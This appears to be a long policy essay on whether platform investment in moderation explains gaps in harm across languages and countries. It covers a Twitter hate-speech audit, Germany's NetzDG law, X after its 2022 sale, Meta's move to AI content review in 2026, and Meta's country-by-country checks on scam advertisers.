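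A better measure is how much more likely hateful tweets were to be removed than similar tweets without hate, as estimated by the audit's statistical model. The difference was about 6 percentage points in English, 4 in French and Spanish, 1 in German, −3 in Portuguese and −8 in Arabic. Its correlation with the number of moderators is about +0.7, or +0.5 with moderators per tweet. This is the best support for the prediction in the Twitter data, but it is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The six estimates are also very imprecise, and without Arabic the correlation drops to about +0.4. Researchers can find a result like this by trying several measures, so it would need confirmation on new data.

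Even a sample of six languages includes two counterexamples to the idea that moderator numbers alone predict where users will see the most hate speech. Portuguese had a small fraction of English's moderators relative to its content, but the least hate speech. French had the most hate speech, although it was much better staffed than Spanish or Arabic.

Prevalence is only loosely connected to moderation. The audit measured it about ten minutes after posting, so it mostly reflects what people chose to write. Moderators could have lowered it by banning abusive users earlier or discouraging people from posting abuse, but politics and culture probably matter more. Subtracting the removed tweets gives a measure closer to what stayed online, and its correlation with moderator numbers is close to zero, at −0.1.

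This comparison doesn't directly test a forecast, because the moderator counts come from autumn 2023, a year after the tweets and after the new owner's large staff cuts. If the cuts were similar in every language, the staffing ranking would have been the same in 2022, but no published figures confirm that they were. X also says that it hires for the languages most common in the reports its moderators review, so its staffing may partly be a response to harm.

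### What the reported moderators could review

The audit includes a simulation of what Twitter's moderators could have achieved if they had worked down a list ranked with the help of a classifier until they ran out of time. The number of tweets they can review in a day is

tweets reviewed = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

Tonneau and colleagues assumed that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours and that three moderators look at each tweet. They also assumed that 31% of X's moderators deal with hate speech, because hate speech accounted for 31% of the company's manual decisions in 2024. They ranked tweets for review by multiplying the classifier's hatefulness score for each tweet by the logarithm of one plus its likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from crowding out everything else.

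By this formula, the moderators employed in 2023 could cover little in some languages. The daily totals of hateful tweets below combine the audit's prevalence estimates with each language's share of the roughly 182 million original tweets posted that day.

| Language | Moderators on hate speech | Tweets they could review in a day | Hateful tweets posted in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 711 | 190,000 | 97,000 |
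| German | 25 | 6,700 | 3,100 |
| French | 16 | 4,300 | 18,000 |
| Spanish | 6 | 1,700 | 39,000 |
| Arabic | 4 | 990 | 30,000 |

In English and German, moderators could review about twice as many tweets as were hateful, so a very good classifier would let them see nearly all of the hate speech. In Arabic, they could review only about 3% of the hateful tweets, even with a perfect classifier.

The simulation's main result is that the reported number of moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets across the six languages. The researchers used early engagement with those tweets to approximate exposure. The moderators would have prevented almost none of it in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese, so the average for English, French and German must have been close to half.

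Staffing is one of the simulation's inputs, so these results support the prediction less strongly than they seem to. The formula makes the number of reviewed tweets proportional to the number of moderators, so a language with hardly any moderators is bound to do badly. The simulation shows how much difference moderators could make under its assumptions, but it isn't independent evidence that they made that difference.

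The audit's data suggest that Twitter did not work this way. A team that reviewed popular tweets first would have removed popular hate speech more often than other hate speech, but Twitter did not. Observed removal rates also differed much less between languages than the simulated rates. In Arabic, 22% of hateful tweets disappeared, far more than four moderators could have reviewed. Unless Twitter had many more Arabic moderators in 2022, most of those tweets must have disappeared for other reasons, such as automated suspensions or users deleting their own posts.

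The simulation may understate how effective moderators could be, because it assumes that three people review each tweet. With one reviewer per tweet, the same team could cover three times as many. But it also makes moderators look more effective by assuming that they recognise every hateful tweet they review and remove it before many people have seen it, even though the ranking uses ten minutes of engagement data.

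Classifier quality matters as well as staffing. *HATEDAY*, by Tonneau and colleagues, tested publicly available models because Twitter's own were not accessible. The best in every language was Perspective, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.31 in French and 0.28 in Spanish, but only 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish, which it does not support. The Turkish score fits the idea that neglected languages get worse tools, but English scored only 0.11 despite having the most training data. The scores are not fully comparable across languages, because this measure tends to be higher where hate speech is more common.

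In the simulation, preventing most exposure to hate speech took about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic. This is partly because people post far more in Arabic. The classifier is also weaker in Arabic, which makes each moderator less effective, so gaps in classifier and moderator investment compound each other.

### What more review would cost

Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators. They put the cost at 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or roughly $400 million a year. Moderating English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, and German alone about $21 million.

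The estimate for all eight languages falls to 1.3% of revenue if one person reviews each tweet and works twice as fast. It covers wages but not managers, training or offices. The hourly rate ranges from $20 for English to $4.53 for Arabic, a figure the researchers based on prices in Egypt.

The cost is this low because a few hateful tweets get most of the engagement. Two-thirds had no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of all engagement. Moderators can therefore protect most users without finding most of the hate speech. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, popular or not, would cost about twice as much, or 16.6% of revenue.

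Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because the task is technically impossible. They point out that the costs for English and German are well below the maximum fines under British and German law. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and the German maximum of €50 million was worth about $52.5 million in 2022.

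A company that thinks only about money will compare the cost of moderation with the fine it expects to pay, not with the largest possible fine. Spending $21 million a year on German moderation to avoid a $52.5 million fine makes sense only if the chance of that fine is above 40% a year. The German fines that the researchers cite were at most a tenth of the maximum. Advertisers and users might give the company other reasons to spend the money.

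The financial case is weaker still for the languages with the largest gaps. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the cost because classifiers handle them badly, and the European and British laws were not written to protect most speakers of these languages. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue, but covering all eight languages would cost 7.9%. French and German together would cost 0.8%, so a company that spent only what European law made worthwhile could improve moderation in both and leave Arabic moderation unchanged.

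## What happened when platforms cut or increased moderation

Languages on Twitter differed in many ways besides how many moderators they had, so changes over time within one country or platform are a better test. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) pushed platforms to moderate more, while the sale of Twitter in 2022 led to staff cuts and looser rules. Meta is now replacing most of its human review with AI. The results aren't known yet, so researchers can state in advance what the investment prediction implies.

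### Germany's law and online hate

Germany's NetzDG required platforms with more than two million registered users in the country to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report. Parliament passed the law in September 2017, after more than a million refugees had arrived in two years. It took effect that October, and fines became possible in January 2018.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) used 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". The Perspective tool scored each tweet's toxicity from 0 to 1.

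The law applied to all of Germany at once, so the researchers had no Germans without the law to serve as a comparison group. Instead they compared the users it was most likely to affect with everyone else:

effect = change among exposed users − change among other users

This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general loss of interest in refugees. The researchers defined "exposed" in two ways: the quarter of users who had posted the most toxic tweets before the law, and followers of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that campaigned against refugees.

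Relative to other users, toxicity fell by 19% among the most toxic quarter of users and by 5% among AfD followers. The 19% fall is roughly the difference between a tweet calling for "refugee scum" to leave Germany and one calling for "these refugees" to leave.

The 5% is the safer estimate, because regression to the mean could account for part of the 19%. Some people land in the most toxic quarter because they happened to write a few very toxic tweets before the law, and their later tweets would probably have been milder anyway. Similar trends in the two groups before the law don't rule this out, because the researchers used the same period to pick the toxic users. The 5% estimate avoids this problem because they did not pick AfD followers by toxicity. An earlier study, cited by Jiménez Durán and colleagues, compared Germany with Austria, where people also speak German but the law doesn't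 apply. It found that hateful tweets on migration and religion fell by about 2.5%.

Twitter's historical data include only tweets that are still online, so the fall includes both tweets that Twitter removed and tweets that people never wrote. Deterrence could help reconcile this result with the low removal rate in German that Tonneau and colleagues measured in 2022–23, because a removal rate doesn't count hate speech that a law discouraged people from posting.

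### Attacks on refugees

The second half of the study examines violence, using 10,080 incidents against refugees that two German organisations recorded between 2016 and 2019. About three-quarters came from police data. Most of the incidents were damage to refugees' homes, and 1,693 were assaults.

To measure local exposure to online hate, the researchers used the AfD's Facebook page, probably the most important place for anti-refugee content in Germany. They worked out where 34,389 of its users lived and calculated the number per inhabitant in each of 4,466 municipalities, which averaged about three per 10,000. If the law reduced violence by reducing online hate, attacks should have fallen most where the page had the most users per inhabitant.

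After the law, attacks fell by 1% relative to other municipalities for each standard deviation more AfD Facebook users per inhabitant, the researchers report. The direction of this effect is clearer than its size. Most municipalities had no attacks in most quarters, so the researchers transformed the counts with a function that resembles a logarithm but allows zeros. With so many zeros, the result does not convert reliably into a percentage. Dividing the estimated fall (0.009) by the average transformed count before the law (0.12) gives about 7.5% instead.

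Several pieces of evidence suggest that the law caused the relative fall in attacks. Parliament set the date, so the timing did not depend on events in any one town. Attacks followed similar trends in more and less exposed municipalities before the law and diverged only afterwards. The researchers also separated the AfD's Facebook users from its voters. After the law, attacks fell in relative terms where the party had many Facebook users but rose where it had many voters. If right-wing areas had calmed down after the refugee crisis, attacks should have fallen in both kinds of area. The total number of Facebook users in a municipality made no difference.

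A separate test compared Germany with "synthetic Germany", an average of 21 other countries weighted to match Germany's earlier record of hate crime. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than synthetic Germany (p = 0.045). The researchers found no similar effect on homicides, which the law should not have affected. Lithuania made up 55% of synthetic Germany, which seems odd, but leaving it out did not change the result.

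How the law reduced attacks is less clear. Surveys showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. The researchers suggest that moderation made attacks harder to organise, because the estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. But they could count the attackers in only 9% of incidents. Group attacks also outnumbered attacks by one person among those incidents, so the larger absolute fall may not be larger in proportion.

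### What the German law says about investment

The study estimates the effect of a package that included the threat of fines, new buttons for reporting posts, compulsory transparency reports and heavy publicity. Twitter received close to 500,000 reports under the law in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets, so there was work for moderators. But because the study has no data on staffing or spending, nobody can use its result to estimate how many attacks an extra hundred moderators would prevent.

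Germany is also unlike the countries where companies invest least. Its main language had plenty of training data, its police recorded attacks, and its courts could enforce fines. Facebook had 95% of the country's daily social media users in 2018, so hateful users had few other platforms to move to. In a country without these advantages, the same legal pressure might achieve less, or it might achieve more because there would be more easy cases to remove.

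The researchers also did not measure over-enforcement. They found no sign that users withdrew from controversial subjects, and visits to the regulated platforms rose by about 9%. However, Germany fell from third to seventeenth place in an expert index of freedom of expression between 2016 and 2020, and the researchers could not tell whether the law contributed. *Germany's NetzDG*, an early study of the law, found that it had not provoked mass takedown requests. Two of the three researchers, Müller and Schwarz, have since argued in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025) that moderation rules should be clear, narrow and based on existing law.

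The German case is good evidence that stronger moderation can reduce harm in a country, but it does not show that differences in moderation explain why some countries suffer more harm than others.

### Hate speech on X after the sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. On 4 November he laid off half of the company's employees, including about 15% of the moderation team, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023).

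*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) is the longest peer-reviewed measurement of what followed Musk's takeover of Twitter. The researchers collected English posts from short, randomly chosen intervals each day between January 2022 and June 2023. They searched for slurs and other hateful terms, then used Perspective, a toxicity classifier, to discard posts that were not toxic or were mainly sexual. They checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand and found that 91 were clearly harmful. For comparison, they also collected posts containing common words such as "thing".

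| Weekly average | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Comparison posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Likes on comparison posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |

Hateful posts became about 38% more common relative to the comparison posts. The paper gives the rise in likes on comparison posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another, though its weekly averages imply 32%. Likes on hateful posts rose by more than any of these figures.

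Koo, Lukito and colleagues (2025) analysed 323,440 tweets about LGBTQIA+ people over six months and found that toxicity, insults and threats increased slightly in the three months after the takeover. This is compatible with a larger increase in slurs, because posts with slurs are rare and can multiply without much effect on the average tone of posts about a subject.

Musk and X said users were seeing less hate speech because X now limited the reach of hateful posts. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform* points out that both sides could be right, since outsiders mostly count posts while X counts views. X told the Australian regulator that posts it labelled as hateful got 81% less reach than healthy posts. If all hateful posts would otherwise get equal reach, X would have had to label about 40% of them to offset a 49% increase in their number. The average hateful post received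 13% more likes after the sale, and likes correlate fairly well with views, which suggests that X did not offset the increase. But Hickey and colleagues had no figures for views before the sale, so they could not check X's claim directly.

### Separating staff cuts from everything else

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to obtain staffing figures from X. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) compares X's staffing when the company was sold with its staffing at the end of May 2023.

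| Worldwide staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

X's moderator count fell by 13%, from 2,720 to 2,356, while the company lost nearly all the engineers who build and maintain its safety systems. X is therefore a poor test of what happens when a platform loses its moderators. It is a better test of losing safety engineers, though classifiers might take months to deteriorate without maintenance.

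After the sale, X's median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. X also received about 23% more reports per day. The share of reports in which it found a violation barely changed, from 0.86% before the sale to 0.75% afterwards. When moderators reject more than 99% of reports, losing one moderator in eight is unlikely to greatly change what users see.

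The size of the increase also suggests that people were writing more hate speech. In the audit by Tonneau and colleagues, 26% of hateful English tweets disappeared within five months. If none had disappeared, about 35% more would have stayed online. Hickey and colleagues measured a larger rise, 49%, even though X was still removing some hate speech. News of the layoffs may have encouraged people to post more, but Musk's promises of looser moderation may have done so too.

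The timing suggests that the promises, rather than the layoffs, set off the rise in hate speech, which began just before the sale, when the old staff were still at work. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected Musk to tolerate it. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), the earlier study whose methods they built on, found that hate speech as a share of what hateful users posted quadrupled immediately after the purchase, a week before the layoffs. The American midterm elections came four days after the layoffs, which makes the November data even harder to interpret.

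X also restored banned accounts, starting in late November. The press reported that it restored 62,000, including 75 with more than a million followers. X told eSafety it had restored 6,103, which the regulator understood to cover Australia. Only 194 of those accounts had been suspended for hateful conduct, but X gave them no extra scrutiny after their return. A few such accounts with large audiences could have had a disproportionate effect.

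In April 2023, X removed protections for transgender people from its policy on hateful conduct. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by about 260% over the whole period after the sale, compared with 42% for racist slurs and roughly 30% for homophobic ones. The loss of staff should have affected all three similarly, so something specific to transgender people was probably involved. That could have been the policy change or the boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender woman, which began the same month. The figures exclude the worst week for each category, which removes only part of any effect from the boycott.

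A forecast of more hate speech after the cuts would have been correct, but the cuts may have caused little of the increase. The study covers only English, so it can't show whether hate speech rose more in neglected languages. The number of moderators based in the Asia-Pacific region fell by 8%, compared with 31% elsewhere. However, many moderators in Asia review posts from other parts of the world, so their location is a poor guide to the languages they cover.

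### What Meta changed in 2025 and 2026

Meta has made similar changes, but over a longer period. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its outside fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct, including on immigration and gender. It also said it would stop using automated systems to search for less serious violations and would rely on users to report them. These were mainly changes in what Meta wanted to remove.

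The largest changes in who does moderation work came in 2026. In March, Meta described experiments with more advanced AI systems for enforcement. In May it announced 8,000 job cuts, including people on its integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

The scale of the plan became public in June. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review and that its share would grow by the end of the year. The "90% of staff" in the headline is probably misleading, because *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a target of more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats. Meta could reach that target while keeping many moderators for other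 formats, appeals or difficult cases.

If the two figures covered the same work, the share done by people would fall from 50% to 10%. Unless the total grew, the number of human reviews would then drop by four-fifths, a far deeper cut than X made to its moderators.

APC, an international network of digital rights groups, warns that weaker integrity teams in the Global South can threaten public safety, and it cites X as a precedent. Facebook's failures in Myanmar make the concern reasonable. X is a weaker precedent because so many things changed there at once.

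The effects of Meta's changes should be easier to separate, because it changed its rules more than a year before the job cuts and the planned expansion of AI review. If hate speech rose in 2025 and then levelled off, the rule changes would be the more likely cause. A new rise from the second half of 2026 would suggest that the job cuts or the expanded AI review were responsible.

### What Meta's error figures leave out

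The Meta employees who criticised the new systems to the Guardian in November 2026 said the systems struggled most outside English. Harrison Dupré reports that the employees also said users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and learned that they no longer existed. People who fear for their jobs have a reason to criticise the systems replacing them, but these employees can also see errors that outsiders cannot.

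Meta replied that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It gave no breakdown by language, so the figures cannot be used to check what the employees said about languages other than English.

Both results could be accurate while the gap between languages grows. Suppose moderators find 60% of violations in English and 30% in Latvian. If AI finds 10% more violations than moderators do in each language, the shares rise to 66% and 33%. Meta could truthfully report the same improvement in both languages, even though the gap would have widened from 30 to 33 percentage points.

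The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the systems make. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, and AI makes over 15% more decisions than the moderators did, the total would rise.

Comparing AI with human moderators sets a different standard in each language. A moderator who reads Quechua through a machine translation into Spanish is much easier to beat than a good English-speaking moderator, so AI could make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators in Quechua and still do badly.

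The closest thing to public figures by language is in the DSA transparency reports, where Meta gives the accuracy of its automated systems in all 24 official EU languages. The law does not require matching figures for human moderators, so readers can track how the automated systems' accuracy changes in each language but cannot reproduce Meta's comparison with humans.

### What to expect in 2027

Replacing human moderators with AI could narrow the gap in moderation between languages, which is one part of the investment gap, because the languages with the fewest moderators have the fewest to lose. If nobody at Meta reads a language, AI review can hardly miss more violations in it than before, and it may well catch some.

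Only people who read a language can correct a system that mistakes ordinary speech in it for abuse, as the Arabic classifier did in 2021. The investment prediction therefore implies that wrongful removals will rise in 2027, relative to English, in languages with little training data. Missed violations should grow most in languages where Meta had many capable moderators but its AI is weak. If Meta instead spends heavily on native speakers to train and check the systems, the prediction implies neither increase, because Meta will have redirected its investment rather than reduced it.

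Meta's next DSA report, due in early 2027, should cover the second half of 2026. Researchers could use the same method as the economists in Germany, comparing the change in each language with the change in English:

relative change = change in error rate in the language − change in error rate in English

They would need to do this separately for false alarms and missed violations, and choose the low-resource languages before looking at the results. Maltese, Irish and Latvian are plausible candidates. If these languages improved as much as English after losing their human reviewers, with no extra spending on training data or native-speaking testers, that would count strongly against the prediction. If errors rose equally in every language, the change would have been harmful, but the investment gap would not have predicted where the harm occurred.

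The company's figures also need an outside check. HateAid (2025), a German non-profit that supports people who face online abuse, reported illegal content to large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 to test how they responded. Those tests began before Meta changed its rules and ended before the 2026 job cuts. Repeating them in 2027, with the same kinds of content, would help show what the cuts and the new systems changed.

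The DSA reports do not cover Burmese. The 232 posts that Human Rights Myanmar tracked provide a starting point for that language, because the group finished tracking them in July 2026, around the time the plan for AI review became public. A second round would need a parallel sample in English. It would also need native speakers to check harmless posts, since the first round looked only at hateful ones.

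## Scam adverts on Meta and advertiser checks introduced country by country

Internal Meta documents suggest that when one country makes the company check who its advertisers are, some of the scam adverts are shown to users in other countries instead. Scammers can buy the same advert in many countries and take money from whoever responds. Hateful posts are less likely to move in this way, because they usually concern people and conflicts close to the writer. If a law stops a German user from abusing refugees, that user has little reason to start posting about Thai politics instead.

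Reuters described the documents in November and December 2025, in stories reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta staff projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. They also estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion scam adverts with clear signs of fraud each day. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a newer figure.

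### How Meta sells and screens adverts

Advertisers on Meta choose which countries to reach, then compete in an automated auction. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans only those with a probability of at least 95%. Likely scammers below the threshold face a "penalty bid", so they must pay more to win. Users who click on a scam advert tend to see more of them, because the ad-personalisation system treats the click as a sign of interest.

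A 95% threshold is lenient towards fraudsters. If banning were Meta's only possible response, the threshold would make sense only if banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one (0.95 ÷ 0.05). If 100 advertisers each scored 90% and the scores were accurate, about 90 would be fraudsters, and Meta would ban none of them. Penalty bids make the policy less lenient, and Stone said that in tests they reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. But they also mean that Meta earns more from each scam advert it still sells.

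Jeff Horwitz, one of the reporters, tested the system in November 2025 with adverts that asked people whether they wanted a 10% return every week. He bought them through agencies whose accounts had extra protection from automatic removal. More than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil saw them. Meta's AI tool offered ten new versions, which Horwitz declined, including one that promised a "proven system" to people tired of living from one pay cheque to the next. The only countries he mentions as off limits were Taiwan and Singapore, which require identity checks.

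### What identity checks would cost

A person can buy most adverts on Meta with only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. A banned scammer can sign up again under another name. Identity checks make this harder, but Meta pays for them only in some countries. The investment prediction should therefore apply to this safeguard as well as to moderators, training data and safety tests.

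Meta's staff estimated that checking every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who failed could cost up to 4.8% of revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be about $7.9 billion, or four times the cost of the checks. The company expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam adverts.

The main cost of better protection against hate speech is wages. Stopping scam adverts also loses Meta sales, because scammers pay for their adverts. In early 2025 Meta told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take action that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, although Meta spokesman Andy Stone said this was not a hard limit.

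The documents also indicate that Meta could introduce advertiser checks in any country within six weeks, compared with about a year for a hate-speech classifier. Meta could therefore add missing checks fairly quickly, while the lack of a classifier may reflect a decision made long ago.

### Where Meta introduced checks

In October 2024, executives presented Mark Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. The plan was based on risk to the company, unlike Facebook's earlier country ratings, which took account of the risk of violence. Other documents describe a "reactive only" approach, under which Meta would check all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone denied that this was company policy.

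After a sharp rise in adverts for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify financial advertisers. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to comply.

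Rules vary among other countries. Singapore's come from its Online Criminal Harms Act (Swipe Insight, *Meta Ads Updates Verification Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Singapore*, 2025). India's cover only securities and investments (Meta, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India*, 2025), and Australia's cover financial services (PPC Land, *Meta expands advertiser verification for Thailand campaigns*). In Thailand, the checks apply only to advertisers who meet Meta's own risk criteria (Hyde-Carter, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*, 2025).

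| Market | Who has to pass a check |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | All advertisers |
| Singapore | All advertisers, by June 2025 |
| India | Advertisers of securities and investments, from July 2025 |
| Australia | Advertisers of financial services |
| Thailand | Advertisers Meta considers risky, from October 2025 |

In December 2025, Meta also added a field for declaring who pays for an advert in Brazil and who benefits from it (*2025 Out-of-cycle changes*, 2025). The notice does not specify which advertisers need to fill it in. Hong Kong's regulators dropped a plan for compulsory checks on financial advertisers after Meta helped them draft a voluntary charter.

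### What happened to scam adverts in Taiwan

Before the stricter rules took effect, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's policies on false advertising or banned products. In Meta's own tests, advertiser checks immediately reduced scam adverts in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that, over a year, investment scams fell by 96% and adverts that impersonated someone fell by 94%.

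These figures measure different things. Meta's 29% is an upper figure for the immediate effect of checks on scam adverts in general. The ministry's figures cover two types of scam and reflect everything Taiwan did about them, including its own AI system for scanning adverts, a website for public complaints and fines of about $590,000 in 2025. The ministry also had an interest in showing that its policy worked. Because Taiwan acted after a sharp rise in scams, some of the fall might have happened anyway.

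Identity checks could not have stopped all problematic adverts. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that compares total volume, verified advertisers produced a third of it. Weak rules also allow some scams that no check would stop. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules.

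### Where the blocked adverts went

An advertiser can run one campaign in several countries. If the advertiser fails the check for Taiwan, Meta shows the adverts more often in the campaign's other countries, so a scammer does not have to change the campaign. Meta staff wrote in March 2025 that revenue from adverts blocked in Taiwan "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and added, "This would go for harm as well." Meta's public instructions for Thailand are consistent with this. Hyde-Carter warns advertisers, including those with global campaigns, that they cannot reach users in Thailand without verification, but mentions no penalty in other countries.

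Reuters reports that Meta's experiments found this rerouting, so the evidence that adverts moved is fairly strong. Carrier Management (2025) carries the same story without independent confirmation. The published accounts leave out how many adverts moved, which countries received them and how much money people there lost. Losses elsewhere may not rise by as much as they fall in the country that introduces checks, since an advert in Chinese for fake health supplements would fool few people in Brazil. An advert aimed only at Taiwan would also not appear elsewhere unless the scammer set up a new campaign, and the documents do not show how often that happened.

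### Why one country's gap depends on the others

This example uses invented numbers to show how displacement changes the prediction. Suppose three countries each see 1,000 scam adverts. Checks block 29% of the adverts in any country that has them, and 80% of the blocked adverts reappear, split equally among the countries without checks.

| Countries with checks | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
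| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A | 710 | 1,116 | 1,116 | 2,942 |
| A and B | 710 | 710 | 1,464 | 2,884 |
| A, B and C | 710 | 710 | 710 | 2,130 |

Country C ends up with 46% more scams after A and B introduce checks, even though its own protection has not changed. The first two countries' checks reduce the total by only 4%. When C introduces checks too, the total falls by another 26%, because no unchecked country is left for the adverts to move to. Meta's staff likewise concluded that unless the company enforced checks globally, it would mostly be moving scams from one country to another.

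Displacement also distorts the results of difference-in-differences, the usual way of measuring a policy's effect and the method economists used for the German law. The method assumes that the policy does not affect the comparison country. But when only A has checks, its scams fall by 290 while B's rise by 116. Comparing the two countries would give an estimate of 406 fewer scams, when the total has fallen by 58.

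That assumption is safer for hate speech. Hiring Burmese moderators is unlikely to increase hate speech in Amharic, so a gap in Ethiopia does roughly the same damage whatever Facebook does in Myanmar. Hateful users may move to another platform, but they mostly keep using the same language and targeting the same groups. Scam tweets disappeared far more often than hateful ones in the Twitter audit, but how easily content can be removed has little to do with whether it moves to another country.

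A forecast of scams therefore needs to compare each country's protection with that of other countries the same advertisers can reach. It should also consider how much money a scammer could make in each country. Horwitz chose India and Brazil because engagement looked cheaper there in Meta's tools, but a scammer might prefer a richer country with partial checks to a poor one with none.

### Adverts from China

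The most important gap may be outside the country where the victims live. China blocks Meta's apps, but Chinese companies bought more than $18 billion of adverts in 2024 to reach people abroad. Meta staff calculated that 19% of that money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. They believed China was the source of about a quarter of all adverts for scams and banned products on Meta's apps.

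Meta set up a special team, which cut the share from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. The company then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

This is better evidence that investment affects harm than most of the social media cases, because the banned share fell when Meta added staff and rose after it withdrew them. Meta also admitted new agencies, however, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from losing the team. A ranking of users' countries by investment would have missed the problem, because the weak point was the screening of advertisers from China, while the victims included people in Taiwan, Canada and the United States.

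Slow human review made the problem worse. When Meta's systems flagged an advert bought through one of its main Chinese agencies, the advert stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days and sometimes never happened.

### Cleaning up the results that regulators saw

Regulators in Japan searched Meta's public database of adverts, the Ad Library, to see how well the company was dealing with scams. Meta staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent adverts. They repeated these searches and deleted the scams that appeared until they had gone four days without finding any. Japan did not introduce the compulsory advertiser checks that Meta had feared, and Meta went on to build keyword lists for other countries.

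Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals protected some users, but they also made the searches a poor measure of fraud. If a tenth of scam adverts matched the keywords, staff could remove every scam from the search results while leaving the other nine-tenths online. A researcher who ranked countries by such searches might find the least fraud in countries where Meta was most worried about regulation.

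Stone also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Some users may have stopped reporting them because reporting had little effect. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

### Regulators and courts in 2026

In March 2026, Meta promised that verified advertisers would provide 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). The Record asked why the target was not 100%, and Meta replied that checks worked best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". The company expects the remaining 10% to come from low-risk businesses such as ice cream shops. But Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, so unverified advertisers could still provide about $20 billion a year, more than staff had projected Meta would earn from adverts for scams and banned goods in 2024.

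A share of revenue can also hide many small advertisers. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (November 2026) quoted Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, as saying that half of its advertisers were verified. It is unclear whether Yeşil meant all advertisers or only those in the region.

Meta failed to properly assess or reduce the risk from scam adverts, which had been seen billions of times in the EU, according to preliminary findings published on 3 December in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission's suggested remedies include verifying advertisers and giving human reviewers better training and resources. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million scam adverts in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls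 on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta can still contest the findings before the Commission decides. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act would be more than $12 billion, based on Meta's 2025 revenue.

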